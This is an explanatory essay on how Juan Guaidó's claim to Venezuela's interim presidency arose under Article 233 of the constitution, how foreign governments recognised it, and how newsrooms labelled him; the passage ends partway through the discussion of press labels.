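# How Juan Guaidó's "interim president" title rose and faded, and when a contested title should be dropped

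## The claim of January 2019 and its constitutional basis

Juan Guaidó is a Venezuelan politician who claimed the interim presidency from January 2019, while Nicolás Maduro occupied the presidential palace and commanded the army. Guaidó had become president of the National Assembly (Asamblea Nacional), Venezuela's single-chamber legislature, on 5 January 2019. On 23 January, he took an oath as interim head of state before a crowd in Caracas. Some 50 to 60 governments eventually accepted his claim. He never governed inside Venezuela, and his own allies voted to abolish the post at the end of 2022. Whether he ever held the office, and if so until when, depends largely on one article of the 1999 constitution. The dispute began with a legislative election three years before the oath.

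In December 2015 an alliance of opposition parties won 109 of the National Assembly's 167 seats, the first opposition majority since 1999. Venezuela's supreme court, which the outgoing legislature had just filled with Maduro's allies, suspended some of the new deputies over alleged irregularities in their election. The assembly swore them in anyway, and from then on the court treated the whole body as in contempt (*desacato*). The court reviewed this history in its ruling 155 of 28 March 2017 (Tribunal Supremo de Justicia, 2017). That month it also took the assembly's legislative powers for itself, then revised the decision a few days later (Bundestag Research Services, 2021). The retreat made little difference. Maduro called an election for a Constituent Assembly, the opposition boycotted it, and in August 2017 the new body transferred the legislature's powers to itself. The National Assembly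 continued to meet and pass resolutions.

The Constituent Assembly also brought the presidential election forward to 20 May 2018. By then the government had jailed, exiled or barred most of Maduro's popular rivals, and the main opposition coalition refused to take part. Perseus Strategies' *Legal Analysis Explaining Why Juan Guaidó Holds a Unique and Legitimate Claim*, an opinion written in Guaidó's support, gives the official turnout as 46.02 per cent, compared with almost 80 per cent in 2013. Maduro received 67.84 per cent of the vote and the runner-up 20.93 per cent. Two days after the vote, the National Assembly declared the election "non-existent" and said it would not recognise any oath Maduro took on the basis of it.

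Maduro took the oath of office before the supreme tribunal on 10 January 2019. The National Assembly declared itself "in emergency" that day, as Diario La Región's *Asamblea Nacional se declara en emergencia por jura de Maduro* (2019) reported, and Guaidó called an open public meeting for the next day. The deputies formally declared Maduro a usurper on 15 January. On 21 January the tribunal declared all the assembly's acts void, and on 23 January Guaidó took his own oath.

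### Title, recognition and control

In most countries, the president has legal title to the office, recognition from other states and effective control of the government. *Legal title* is the right to an office under the country's own law. *Recognition* is a declaration by another state that it treats a person or body as the government. *Effective control* is actual command of territory, officials and armed forces. In Venezuela, Maduro had effective control throughout the years of Guaidó's claim. Guaidó had considerable recognition but no control, and lawyers disputed his legal title.

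The Bundestag Research Services quote the international lawyer Jost Delbrück, who holds that a state's own constitution, not international law, determines how its government comes to office. Foreign states therefore cannot give a challenger a constitutional title he lacks by recognising him, and recognising him too early does not make him legitimate. The number of governments that sided with Guaidó is weak evidence that he was right about the constitution.

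Under Article 233, the clause Guaidó relied on, the head of the assembly *se encargará* ("will take charge") of the presidency. The article has no noun for this role, and the assembly's own term, *presidente encargado* (literally "president in charge"), comes from the verb. The usual English was "interim president", which Trump (2019) used in *Statement Announcing United States Recognition of National Assembly President Juan Gerardo Guaidó* on the day of the oath; "acting president" refers to the same claim. The Spanish is a little more exact than either because it suits a person who adds the duties of the presidency to a job he already has, and Guaidó remained head of the assembly while he claimed the presidency. Both sides have used the word. On 3 January 2026 the Tribunal Supremo de Justicia (2026) ordered Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, to exercise the presidency as *encargada*.

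### From a void election to an empty office

Venezuela's constitution lists six "absolute absences" of a president in Article 233: death, resignation, removal by a ruling of the supreme tribunal, permanent physical or mental incapacity (which a medical board must certify and the assembly approve), abandonment of the post as declared by the assembly, and recall by popular vote. Who takes over depends on when the absence occurs:

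- If a president-elect is lost before taking office, a new election follows within 30 consecutive days, and the president of the National Assembly takes charge until the winner takes office.
- If a sitting president is lost in the first four years of the six-year term, a new election again follows within 30 days, but the executive vice-president takes charge.
- If a sitting president is lost in the last two years, the executive vice-president serves out the term.

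The head of the legislature therefore takes charge only when the country loses a president-elect. Venezuelans were familiar with this point well before 2019. In December 2012, when the re-elected Hugo Chávez was gravely ill, Caracas Chronicles' *Article 233 Chronicles (Updated)* (2012) translated the clause for English readers and emphasized the words "President Elect".

The opposition argued that the May 2018 vote was not a valid election under the constitution, so when Maduro's first term ended on 10 January 2019, there was no president-elect for the 2019–2025 term. In its view, Maduro was therefore holding the office without a right to it, and Article 138 makes the acts of a usurped authority void. Somebody had to hold the presidency until a proper election, and in the nearest case the constitution covers, that person is the head of the assembly.

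The deputies themselves treated Article 233 as only the nearest comparable rule. In the Asamblea Nacional's *Acuerdo sobre la declaratoria de usurpación de la Presidencia de la República* (2019), the resolution of 15 January, they conceded that the constitution had no "express solution" for the usurpation and that they therefore had to apply Article 233 "by analogy". Read literally, the clause did not fit, because it deals with a president-elect who becomes unavailable. If the election was valid, Maduro had been president-elect and was still available; if it was void, there had never been a president-elect.

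To support the analogy, the deputies added two articles from the end of the constitution. Article 333 provides that the constitution keeps its force even if an act of force stops its observance, and that every citizen, in office or not, then has a duty to help restore it. Under Article 350 the people "shall disown" any regime that violates democratic principles or human rights. The deputies used Article 350 to justify disobedience, above all by soldiers and police, to whom the resolution promised guarantees if they changed sides. They drew a broader power from Article 333, to legislate for a situation the constitution's drafters had not foreseen. Neither article names an office or contains a time limit. Whatever title Guaidó had came from Article 233, and the other two articles could at most explain why the assembly was free to apply it beyond its wording.

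Perseus Strategies reached the same conclusion by arguing abandonment, which is one of the grounds listed in Article 233 and is for the assembly to declare. Its opinion argues that Maduro abandoned the presidency when he gave up the requirement to win a fair election, and that the assembly had said so in resolutions from 9 January 2017 onwards. But under the second half of Article 233, when a sitting president abandons his post, the executive vice-president takes over. The January 2017 declaration came one day before the first four years of the term ended, so it would have put the vice-president in charge and required an election within 30 days. A later declaration would have left the vice-president in office until January 2019. The head of the assembly does not take charge in either case. To justify Guaidó's claim, the opinion has to treat Maduro as having abandoned the post as president-elect,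 a status the assembly denied he had. The assembly's argument by analogy is more candid and better.

### The objections

Maduro had taken the oath before the supreme tribunal. Under Article 231, the elected candidate takes office on 10 January before the assembly or, if some supervening cause prevents that, before the tribunal. An assembly's refusal to receive the oath looks very much like such a cause. The tribunal had also ruled in 2013, when Chávez was too ill to attend his own inauguration, that a re-elected president could swear in later and that missing the date created no absence at all. The venue alone therefore does not seem to have left the office empty. But the opposition's main claim was that the May 2018 vote was not a valid election. Article 231 applies only to a candidate who has been elected, so if the opposition was right, the oath could not make Maduro president.

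A void election, however, is not among the six absences. Supporters of the analogy usually argue that a constitution cannot be meant to leave the country without a president, so where it has no rule for a situation, the closest one applies. They often admitted that the fit was loose. In January 2019 Diario de Los Andes' *Claves para entender las acciones de la Asamblea Nacional*, an explainer sympathetic to the deputies, said that Article 233 clearly did not apply but was the best legal remedy available. The other side has since faced a similar objection. After the tribunal put Rodríguez in charge in 2026, Caracas Chronicles' *What the Venezuelan Constitution Says When the President is Absent* (2026) pointed out that the constitution has no category of "forced absence" for Maduro's case either; he was absent temporarily or permanently, and each has its own rules. This does not prove Guaidó's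 reading, but it suggests that neither side has consistently kept to the constitution's list.

More damaging, to my mind at least as a matter of text, would be the question of who may declare an election void.

Article 187 of Venezuela's constitution lists the assembly's powers in twenty-four items. These include judging the credentials of its own members, but not judging a presidential election. The opposition had to derive that power from the general duty to restore the constitution under Article 333, or from the idea that the assembly, as the last body with an honest mandate, was the constitution's "primary interpreter".

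The supreme tribunal rejected that idea. A later ruling (Tribunal Supremo de Justicia, 2020) restated its decision of 21 January 2019 that the assembly had defied the court's orders since 2017, had no valid board, and had usurped authority, so all its acts were void under Article 138. If that is correct, Guaidó was not even head of the assembly, and there was nobody for Article 233 to put in charge. The constitution does give the court's Constitutional Chamber some authority over the assembly, for instance when a president challenges a law as unconstitutional. The opposition answered that Maduro controlled the court, and it treated as legitimate the magistrates whom the assembly had itself appointed in July 2017. Each body declared the other's acts void under the same article, and Venezuela had no third institution that both sides would have obeyed.

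### The statute of February 2019 and the thirty days

Anyone who takes charge of the presidency under Article 233 does so pending an election, which must be held within 30 consecutive days. That period ended on 9 February if counted from 10 January 2019, or on 22 February if counted from Guaidó's oath. No election took place by either date, and Guaidó could not hold one because the electoral council answered to Maduro. Diario de Los Andes had already called the timetable unworkable for that reason in January.

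The assembly replied on 5 February, four days before the earlier deadline, with the *Estatuto que rige la transición a la democracia* (Asamblea Nacional, 2019). This transition statute has 39 articles and is based on Article 333 of the constitution. It divides the change of government into three stages: the end of Maduro's rule, a provisional government of national unity, and free elections. Article 8 of the statute repeats that no president-elect exists for 2019–2025. Under Article 14, the president of the assembly "is" the legitimate *presidente encargado* in accordance with Article 233 of the constitution, and the assembly supervises his acts. He could appoint boards to run state companies abroad and a special attorney to defend the state's interests there.

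Under Article 25, the 30 days begin only "once the usurpation has ceased". The head of the assembly then serves for 30 consecutive days as *presidente encargado*, to form the unity government and prepare the vote. If a free election is technically impossible in that time, Article 26 allows the assembly to confirm him as "provisional president", a separate title that Guaidó never held. The election must then take place within twelve months.

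The deputies kept the limit but moved its starting point to an event that had not happened. There is a respectable argument for doing so. A deadline for holding an election presupposes somebody able to hold it, and if Maduro could defeat the clause by staying in power for a month, usurpation would become lawful just by continuing. The *Pronunciamiento sobre la legitimidad* (2019) of the Academia de Ciencias Políticas y Sociales, Venezuela's official academy for law and politics, agrees with the statute about its legal nature, describing the statute as an act in direct and immediate execution of the constitution.

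But Article 14 of the statute applied the clause immediately, giving Guaidó the title, while Article 25 postponed the time limit set in the same sentence. This turned a caretaker's post of about a month into one that would last as long as his opponent stayed in power. The statute's only firm date for the first stage concerned the assembly, whose term was to run until 4 January 2021. A new legislature, elected in the last quarter of 2020, would take its seats the next day. Article 39 left anything the drafters had not foreseen to the assembly.

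### Was he "self-proclaimed"?

Many reports called Guaidó the "self-proclaimed" president. The constitutional lawyer Allan Brewer-Carías, emeritus professor at the Universidad Central de Venezuela, rejected that description in *Juan Guaidó no se “autoproclamó”*, dated 6 March 2019. He argued that the duties of the head of the assembly include taking charge of the presidency when there is no elected president, and that Guaidó had accepted those duties in his oath of 5 January. On this reading, the presidency passed to Guaidó by operation of law when the old term ended on 10 January with no legitimate successor, and he needed no second oath. Brewer-Carías considered Guaidó's act on 23 January an important political formality that expressed a position he already held. He maintained this view in *Comentarios constitucionales sobre una transición que no fue* (Brewer Carías, 2023), after the interim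 government had ended.

The events between 10 and 23 January fit this argument poorly. On 10 January Guaidó declared that the country had no head of state or commander-in-chief but did have a National Assembly. He did not say that he was now president. Two days later DW's *Venezuela opposition head* (2019) reported him as saying that he *could* replace Maduro temporarily. The resolution of 15 January does not name him as president of anything but the assembly. It asked the assembly's head to ensure that the transition rules were followed, and it anticipated a gradual transfer of executive powers to the legislature as a body. Diario de Los Andes reported that some deputies recorded their dissent that day because they thought the moment had come for Guaidó to assume the presidency. They would have had no reason to press for this if he had already become president on 10 January. Luis Almagro,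 secretary general of the Organization of American States and a firm ally, welcomed the resolution and spoke of the "need to apply" Article 233, according to Diario La Región's *Luis Almagro apoya que el Parlamento venezolano llame usurpador a Maduro* (2019).

Nearly everyone involved seems to have regarded taking office as a step still to come, on a date that could be chosen. According to the explainer in Diario de Los Andes, an oath would be more a political response than a legal necessity, and it should wait until conditions at home and abroad could make it effective. Guaidó also risked arrest, which would have passed the chair of the assembly to a deputy from another party. Brewer-Carías can correctly reply that a person may hold an office for some days before daring to exercise it. But his own account relies on the resolution of 15 January to establish what had happened on the 10th,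 and if the office had passed automatically, it should not have had to wait for a vote to interpret it.

Guaidó's supporters did not agree about the oath either. The rival Tribunal Supremo de Justicia, formed by the assembly's magistrates in exile, treated it as a legal act, stating that Guaidó took "the oath of law" as *presidente encargado* before the assembly's board, its deputies and the people in an open meeting. If the law required that oath, the title began on 23 January and not on the 10th, as Brewer-Carías holds; otherwise, the exile court gave legal weight to a ceremony.

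The claim was the National Assembly's work as well as Guaidó's. Diario El Vistazo reported that on 8 January, before Maduro's inauguration, deputies were already weighing a transition statute against the direct use of Article 233. The lawyer José Ignacio Hernández took part in the assembly's discussions of the legal basis from December 2018, according to a publisher's synopsis of his book at the bookseller Blackwell's. On 5 February the assembly put the title into a statute. "Self-proclaimed" is a fair description of 23 January, when Guaidó declared himself interim president before any vote had given him the office by name. But it misleads if readers take it to mean that no institution backed him, and after 5 February it omits the statute, the most important thing the assembly did. Saying that he claimed the interim presidency as head of the National Assembly, under Article 233, takes more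 words but avoids both problems.

### When the title should have ended

Maduro's government held that his election and oath were valid, so the presidency was never vacant and "interim president" was only a name Guaidó gave himself. Anyone who uses effective control as the test would also conclude that Guaidó was never interim president, since he never had any.

Bundestag Research Services read Article 233 as allowing the head of the assembly to take over for 30 days to arrange an election. If the article and its deadline did apply, then on that reading the title lapsed on 9 or 22 February 2019, when many newspapers had not yet settled on what to call him. The article's wording is somewhat more favourable to Guaidó. It sets 30 days for holding the election, but puts the head of the assembly in charge "while" a new president is elected and takes office. It does not provide for the case where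 no election is held. The caretaker's authority could end with the missed deadline, or he could stay until somebody is elected, in breach of a duty he cannot perform. The second reading is closer to the grammar, but the first better fits the evident purpose of keeping the interval short.

Brewer-Carías's argument implies that the interim presidency belonged to whoever headed the assembly, since it came to Guaidó as a duty of that office. The assembly elects its president for one year at a time under Article 194, so the claim needed renewing every January, and a different choice of speaker would have produced a different interim president. When the assembly later split and its pro-government members elected Luis Parra as their own president, the identity of the interim president depended on which of the two votes counted. Deputies serve for five years under Article 192, so the 2015 legislature's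 term ended on 4 January 2021, and on this reading Guaidó's title ended with it. Bundestag Research Services reached much the same conclusion in February 2021, finding that losing the presidency of the assembly removed essentially all legitimacy from his claim to lead the government.

His side avoided that result by extending the assembly's own mandate until free elections could take place, on a principle of "constitutional continuity". The transition statute had plainly set a date that contradicted this extension, but it also left anything it did not foresee to the assembly, and Article 333 sets no dates. A writer who accepts the extension in effect accepts that the title would last until Maduro fell or the deputies changed their minds. The deputies changed theirs on 30 December 2022, while Maduro was still in power.

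## Foreign recognition at its height in 2019

Donald Trump recognised Guaidó within minutes of the oath on 23 January, according to a paper in the records of the German parliament, the Bundestag. Eleven members of the Lima Group, a set of governments in the Americas that had sought a way out of the Venezuelan crisis since 2017, signed a declaration recognising him the same day (Lima Group, 2019). They were among thirteen members that had announced on 4 January that they would not accept Maduro's new term as legitimate (Lima Group, 2019). The other two, Guyana and Saint Lucia, did not sign the declaration recognising Guaidó. Mexico, also a member, signed neither text and called for non-intervention. Nineteen members of the Organization of American States (OAS) had also rejected the legitimacy of Maduro's new term on 10 January, as reported in Caracas Chronicles' *At the OAS, Nineteen Countries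 Move to Reject the Legitimacy* (2019).

Europe moved more slowly. On the day of the oath, Federica Mogherini, the European Union's foreign policy chief, supported the National Assembly but not Guaidó's presidency, which Agence Europe reported under the headline *EU does not officially recognise self-proclaimed President Juan Guaidó*. On 26 January several member states gave Maduro eight days to call an election. In its *Declaration by the High Representative on behalf of the EU* (2019), issued the same day, the European Union threatened further action, including on "recognition of the country's leadership". On 31 January, before the deadline expired, the European Parliament recognised Guaidó in its *Resolution on the situation in Venezuela* (2019), which passed by 439 votes to 104, with 88 abstentions.

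The eight days ran out on 4 February, and nineteen EU governments jointly recognised Guaidó. Malta followed on 5 February, Ireland on the 6th, Bulgaria on the 7th and Romania on the 8th, bringing the total to 23, according to a list of all 28 member states in Bundestag Research Services' *Zum Stand der Anerkennung einer Interimspräsidentschaft in Venezuela durch die EU-Mitgliedstaaten* (2019). Italy, Greece, Cyprus, Slovakia and Slovenia had not recognised him by 12 February, though Greece and Slovenia did so later.

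### What the governments wrote

In a statement published by the White House, Trump said he was "officially recognizing" the head of the assembly as "the Interim President of Venezuela". His stated reason was that the assembly had found Maduro illegitimate and the presidency therefore vacant. He did not give a purpose for the recognition or say when it would end.

The eleven Lima Group governments tied their recognition to what Guaidó had done that day, which the English versions describe differently. In the Canadian translation he "accepted responsibility as interim President". In Argentina's version the Lima Group (2019) governments recognise a man who "has taken office today". Under the Argentine wording his title began with the oath, while the Canadian wording could also fit Brewer-Carías's view that the office was already his. In both versions the governments call for early elections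 in a separate paragraph, but do not make recognition conditional on them. By 4 February the Lima Group (2019) had gone further by admitting Guaidó's government as a member, agreeing to work with his envoys, and calling on the Venezuelan army to obey him as commander-in-chief.

The nineteen European governments were more guarded. In their *Joint declaration on Venezuela* (2019), published by the UK government, they "acknowledge and support" Guaidó as president ad interim "in order for him to call" free elections. Poland's *Declaration of support for Mr. Juan Guaidó* (2019) also "acknowledges" him for that purpose. Some signatories used a stronger verb in their own statements. Spain "officially recognises" him in La Moncloa's *Official declaration by President of the Government on Venezuela* (2019). Denmark's foreign minister, Anders Samuelsen, recognised him "until new free and democratic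 elections take place" in a tweet collected by Reform.news. The European Parliament also wanted the EU to recognise him until new elections could be called.

Samuelsen's "until" makes a free election the end point of recognition, so recognition continues if none takes place. The joint declaration instead gives Guaidó the task of calling an election but has no provision for his failure. A government that signed it could later argue that recognition had lost its point once he plainly could not call an election, or that he still had the task to complete. Trump, the Lima Group and the nineteen European governments all appealed to Venezuela's constitution, but none of them set a calendar date or repeated the thirty days that Article 233 allows for the election.

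### Why the EU had no formula of its own

EU foreign policy positions needed the consent of all 28 governments (The Local, *Italy blocks EU's bid to get tough on Venezuela*, 2019), and Italy's two ruling parties disagreed about recognising Guaidó. Manlio Di Stefano, a foreign undersecretary from the anti-establishment 5-Star Movement, refused recognition on the principle of non-interference (ANSA, *Govt split over Maduro, Guadò standoff in Venezuela*, 2019). Matteo Salvini's League wanted to recognise Guaidó, and Salvini conceded on television that Italy was "not looking very good on this" (Reuters, published by VOA as *Divided Italy Blocks EU Statement on Recognizing Venezuela's Guaido*). Even the Italian president, whose role is mainly ceremonial, asked the coalition to join the common EU line. On 4 February the Italian government asked for three more hours, then refused to join it.

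Italy vetoed a text, printed by ANSA (2019), in which the EU would have reaffirmed its support for the assembly and its president, while individual states recognised Guaidó under their "national prerogatives". Those states were going to recognise him anyway. The text would not have made the EU recognise him, because recognising a foreign leader is up to the member states. Agence Europe's *EU notes establishment of a new national assembly* restated in January 2021 that the EU has no competence to do so.

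Mogherini was left with a formula that all 28 member states could accept. In a statement quoted in MaltaToday's *Sant bursts MEPs' bubble*, she said they recognised the National Assembly as the legitimate institution and recognised "the role of its president". This covers Guaidó as head of the legislature without addressing the presidency of the republic. The European Parliament could go further because its vote bound no government. It confirmed its recognition in March by 310 votes to 120, with 152 abstentions, in its *Resolution on emergency situation in Venezuela* (2019). The majority was smaller than in January, but the two votes are not quite comparable because the March text covered more than the title.

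Some governments' policies on recognition also made it difficult to recognise Guaidó. Ireland traditionally recognises states, not regimes, and The Irish Times reported that its foreign minister, Simon Coveney, at first said it would not recognise him. Two days after the joint declaration, Coveney announced Ireland's "support" for Guaidó, which the German list records as recognition.

### Counting the recognitions

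Counts of the European countries that recognised Guaidó on 4 February 2019 differ. Reuters reported eleven EU countries, perhaps because it wrote before the others had announced. US Secretary of State Pompeo listed sixteen in *Recognition of Juan Guaido as Venezuela's Interim President by Several European Countries* (2019), and the joint declaration has nineteen signatories. Pompeo omitted Belgium, Croatia and Hungary, while MaltaToday put Belgium, Finland and Sweden among the countries that had offered only support, though all five had signed the same declaration. The count depends on whether the declaration's phrase "acknowledge and support" amounts to recognition, and people who read it that week disagreed about that.

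The worldwide totals also rose over time. Pompeo's sixteen countries joined the United States and "more than 23" others, for a total of just over 40. Two days later, AFP's *Guaido rallies EU support as Venezuelan army blocks aid shipment* (2019) also gave more than 40. The Congressional Research Service's *Venezuela*, a briefing for members of the US Congress, listed the United States, Canada and more than 35 others. By the UN meetings of September 2019, AFP put the figure above 50, and the European Parliament's *Venezuelan crisis* still gave "over 50" in January 2020.

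In December 2021 Samuel Moncada, Maduro's ambassador to the UN, said that 60 countries had supported Guaidó in 2019 and that only 16 of 193 now refused to recognise Maduro, according to the Venezuelan foreign ministry. Diario de Los Andes gave a similar figure, "almost 60" governments, in a report on a UN vote that went Maduro's way. A high starting figure suited Moncada because it made the fall look steeper, and it suited Guaidó's allies because it made his support look stronger, so neither side had much reason to correct it downwards. Moncada's two figures also measure different things, because a government can refuse to recognise Maduro without recognising Guaidó. At the OAS, nineteen states rejected Maduro's term on 10 January 2019, but only sixteen recognised Guaidó at the session two weeks later.

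For the autumn of 2019, "more than 50" is the better-supported figure. A list is more useful than any total because readers can check it. The German list dates each recognition and footnotes the recognizing government's own words where the researchers could find them. Venezuela Blog's *Interactive Map* sorts countries by degree of recognition instead of a simple yes or no.

### Maduro's backers and the seat at the United Nations

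Russia, China, Cuba, Iran, Turkey, Syria and Nicaragua stood by Maduro, as did Bolivia until its government changed in November 2019. Russia was one of his main arms suppliers, and its state oil company, Rosneft, had invested heavily in Venezuelan oilfields. China, which had lent Venezuela about $67 billion, soon spoke more cautiously, saying it was in contact with all sides. Mexico and Uruguay took neither side and called a conference of neutral countries in Montevideo for 7 February.

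On 28 February 2019 the UN Security Council voted on two rival draft resolutions. The American draft, which called for new elections and supported Guaidó, won nine votes to three, but Russia and China vetoed it. The Russian draft, which called for talks, failed by four votes to seven. The Council therefore took no position on who was president.

Venezuela's seat in the General Assembly depended on a separate procedure. Each year a Credentials Committee examines the letters that governments send to accredit their delegates, and the Assembly approves its report. Two Venezuelan delegations came to New York in September 2019. Delcy Rodríguez, then vice-president, and the foreign minister, Jorge Arreaza, led the official one. Julio Borges, who ran foreign affairs for Guaidó, lobbied in the corridors with the other. Olson (2019) reported in *At UN, Venezuela's Rival Delegations Circle Each Other*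 that the two groups took care never to meet and that the UN system considered Maduro the head of state.

On 18 December 2019 the UN General Assembly approved its Credentials Committee's report, and Maduro's envoys kept Venezuela's seat (*Credentials of representatives to the seventy-fourth session of the General Assembly*, 2020). Peru, speaking for several countries, said this was not "tacit recognition" of Maduro, and Finland repeated for the EU that his election lacked legitimacy, according to a United Nations summary. Venezuela's delegate called the acceptance of his credentials a "guarantee of peace", according to the UN record of the debate. Peru was right about the law, since the Assembly was deciding only who could speak for Venezuela there. But Guaidó had no representative in the seat, even though more than a quarter of the members recognised him as president. Three years later,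 at the seventy-seventh session, the United States still dissociated itself from the committee's acceptance of Maduro's representative.

Other organisations had to make the same choice. The OAS accepted Guaidó's envoy, Gustavo Tarre, in April 2019. At six meetings from October 2019 to October 2022, the credentials committee of the IOPC Funds, which compensate victims of tanker oil spills, considered two letters for Venezuela, one signed by Guaidó as president (IOPC Funds, 2024).

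### What recognition delivered

Recognition helped Guaidó most where a foreign government already held what he wanted. Within days of his oath, the White House announced that the United States had authorised him to receive Venezuelan state assets at the Federal Reserve and other insured American banks. On 25 January the National Assembly gave him authority over the state's and the central bank's accounts, worth about 340 million dollars. In February it named new boards for the state oil company, PDVSA, and its American refining subsidiary, Citgo. That spring Guaidó's side paid 71 million dollars in interest on a PDVSA bond that matured in 2020.

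The assembly also passed annual budgets for the interim government. Much of the money came from Venezuelan funds that Washington had frozen, and the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers sanctions for the US Treasury, had to release it.

| Year | Budget (million dollars) | Of which through OFAC |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 80.0 | 61.6 |
| 2021 | 152.4 | 72.0 |
| 2022 | 56.6 | 54.8 |

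About two-thirds of the three-year total passed through that office in Washington, and in 2022 nearly all of it did. By August 2022, the lawyers defending Citgo had run up more than $63 million in fees since 2019, and three firms were threatening to stop work over unpaid bills. Some of the money reached Venezuela in 2020, when the interim government used frozen funds to pay health workers during the pandemic. The board it had appointed for the central bank reported in February 2023 that it had recovered more than $346.9 million over three years from accounts at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

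Recognition also let Guaidó fill diplomatic posts abroad. The Lima Group governments had promised to deal with his representatives, and Argentina accepted an ambassador from him. At home he had very few posts to offer. In August 2019 he created a "centre of government" under Leopoldo López, the leader of his party, who was then living in the Spanish embassy in Caracas. Its members had portfolios but were called "presidential commissioners" rather than ministers, and Maduro kept the ministries, along with their staff and buildings.

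Maduro also kept control of most of the military, as the Congressional Research Service noted early on. Within two days of the Lima Group's appeal to the soldiers, AFP reported that they had blocked a shipment of aid. The American embassy is perhaps the plainest example of how little Guaidó controlled. When Maduro broke off relations on 23 January and gave US diplomats 72 hours to leave, Washington replied that its relations were with Guaidó's government and that the embassy would stay open. Maduro twice extended the deadline. Guaidó could invite the diplomats to stay but had no police to protect them, and on 12 March the United States announced that it was withdrawing them.

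### The law on recognising too early

The usual test of a government in international law is effective control, regardless of how the ruler came to power. This is partly practical, since other states need to know who can carry out a treaty, guard an embassy or answer for the army. There have long been rival approaches, including two Latin American doctrines of the early twentieth century mentioned by the Bundestag Research Services. Under the Tobar doctrine, governments should withhold recognition from a regime that took power unconstitutionally until the people have endorsed it. Under the Estrada doctrine, named after a Mexican foreign minister, governments should avoid passing judgment on each other's legitimacy. In 2019 Mexico's position was close to the Estrada doctrine, while the other Lima Group governments were closer to the Tobar doctrine.

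Recognition can also come too soon. Bundestag Research Services quote Jost Delbrück, who holds that other states may recognise a challenger before the struggle for power has ended, but only once it has objectively been decided in his favour. A state that acts sooner repudiates the legitimate government and incurs liability towards it. Nobody could say in February 2019 that Guaidó had won. Some of his supporters believed that he was about to, and for them recognition was partly a forecast and partly a way to make it come true, but Delbrück's rule permits recognition on neither ground.

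The Research Services, whose lawyers advise members of the Bundestag but do not speak for the parliament, took up the question at once in *Zur Anerkennung ausländischer Staatsoberhäupter* (2019), finished on 7 February. Two days later, Daily Sabah's *Guaido's recognition as Venezuelan leader 'inadmissible' under international law, Bundestag experts say* (2019) reported that they saw "strong reasons" to regard the recognition as interference. The headline was firmer than the experts' own language. *Legal questions concerning recognition of the interim president in Venezuela* (2019), the fullest of their papers, dated 15 February, called the recognition "questionable" because it came before Guaidó had consolidated any power and because Germany, by citing Article 233, had taken sides in a dispute over another country's constitution.

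They also found it out of keeping with German practice. For decades Berlin had maintained that it recognised states, not governments, as a minister said in 1979 about Namibia and Rhodesia. When it supported the rebels' council in Libya in 2011 and the opposition coalition in Syria, both during civil wars, it called each the "legitimate representative" of its people and avoided formal legal recognition. Berlin could have used this weaker wording for Guaidó but chose a stronger one, although Venezuela was not in a civil war.

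The study wrongly assumes that Guaidó's case depended on an October 2018 ruling in which the opposition's supreme court in exile removed Maduro from office. The assembly had in fact relied on its analogy with Article 233. This error weakens the study's constitutional argument but not its objection about timing, which would hold whatever the basis of the claim. In the Danish Parliament, the foreign minister was asked in a written question whether he shared the study's doubts about interference, since Denmark had also cited Article 233.

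Brewer-Carías offers the best defence of the governments that recognised Guaidó, although his argument concerns Venezuelan law and not the law of recognition. If he is right that Guaidó had charge of the presidency from 10 January, those governments were acknowledging the lawful holder of an office and not promoting a rebel. Delbrück's first principle supports them too, because it requires states to deal with whoever holds office under the country's own law. On this view Maduro was the usurper, and the states that backed him were the ones guilty of premature recognition. But Delbrück applies the same duty to a revolutionary government that has truly established itself, and Maduro would pass that test even as a usurper. A defender of the recognition therefore has to argue that control without legitimacy is no longer enough.

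The Bundestag Research Services saw signs in scholarship and state practice of a tendency to link recognition to legitimacy and a people's right of self-determination, but did not think it had yet displaced effective control as the test in mainstream law. The recognitions of 2019 are evidence of this tendency, since more than 50 governments acted on it. That evidence is weaker than it first appears, because many of the same governments left Maduro's envoys in Venezuela's UN seat, and several European ones chose a verb that let them deny having recognised a government.

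This argument mattered more because money was involved. Kai Ambos, a German international lawyer whom the February study quotes, objected that a state cannot simply confiscate another's property without legal grounds. Recognition offered an answer, because an American bank that paid Guaidó as head of Venezuela's government would be paying the money's owner. But if the recognition was premature, the bank was giving Venezuela's money to someone with no right to it.

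By February 2021 the Research Services had softened their objection about interference. Given the repression under Maduro, they now thought that recognising Guaidó was probably not inadmissible interference, though still an unfriendly act. They had become stricter about timing, because Maduro's party had won control of the National Assembly in the December 2020 election and Guaidó was further from power than when the governments first recognised him.

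## What newsrooms and Wikipedia called Guaidó

Reporters had to decide what to call Guaidó within hours of the oath, before most governments had taken a position. Most American newsrooms called him an opposition leader who had "declared himself" interim president. The Associated Press used that wording in *Opposition Leader Backed by Trump Administration Declares Himself Interim President*, as did KVNF's *Venezuelan Opposition Leader Guaidó Declares Himself President, With U.S. Backing* (2019), a National Public Radio (NPR) story on a local station's website. The New York Times wrote that an opposition leader "swore himself in", in a passage reprinted in Political Wire's *U.S. Recognizes Venezuela Opposition Leader as President* (2019). Zuniga, Faiola and Morello (2019) wrote in the Washington Post's *US recognizes Venezuelan opposition leader as interim president* that the leader of the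 American-backed opposition had "claimed the legitimate mantle of leadership".

At first, the choice of title did not follow party lines. The conservative Washington Times (2019) also called Guaidó "opposition leader" that day, in a sentence reporting that Trump had recognised him as the legitimate president. In Fortune, *Trump Recognizes New Leadership in Venezuela As Protests Continue* (Reints, 2019) gave Guaidó's parliamentary office and then called him the "interim leader" of Venezuela, a post that does not exist in the country's constitution.

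### The labels and what they convey

Five labels were in regular use in 2019 and 2020, and somebody objected to each of them.

| Label | What a reader would take from it | What it leaves out | Who objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition leader | He leads the opponents of a sitting government | His post in the assembly, his claim to the presidency, his recognition abroad | The US State Department, Republican senators, conservative outlets |
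| Self-proclaimed or self-declared president | He gave himself the title | The assembly's resolution and statute, his recognition abroad | Lawyers on his side, some newspaper readers, Senator Marco Rubio |
| Interim president | He holds the office for a time | Maduro's control of the country, the dispute over Article 233 | Maduro's government, left-wing and anti-war critics |
| President of the National Assembly | He heads the legislature | His claim to the presidency | The supreme tribunal and, from January 2020, the backers of Luis Parra |
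| *Presidente encargado* | He has taken charge of the presidency under the constitution | The same as "interim president" | Maduro's government and the broadcasters that supported it |

"Opposition leader" was accurate both before and after the oath, so editors who used it never had to change what they called him. NPR Illinois still used it in February 2020, in the headline *Venezuela Opposition Leader Juan Guaidó Meets With President Trump At White House* (2020). But the phrase doesn't distinguish Guaidó from Venezuela's many other opposition leaders, none of whom claimed to be president. The Associated Press and the New York Times wrote "an opposition leader", which reads as a description, while "opposition leader Juan Guaidó" reads like a title.

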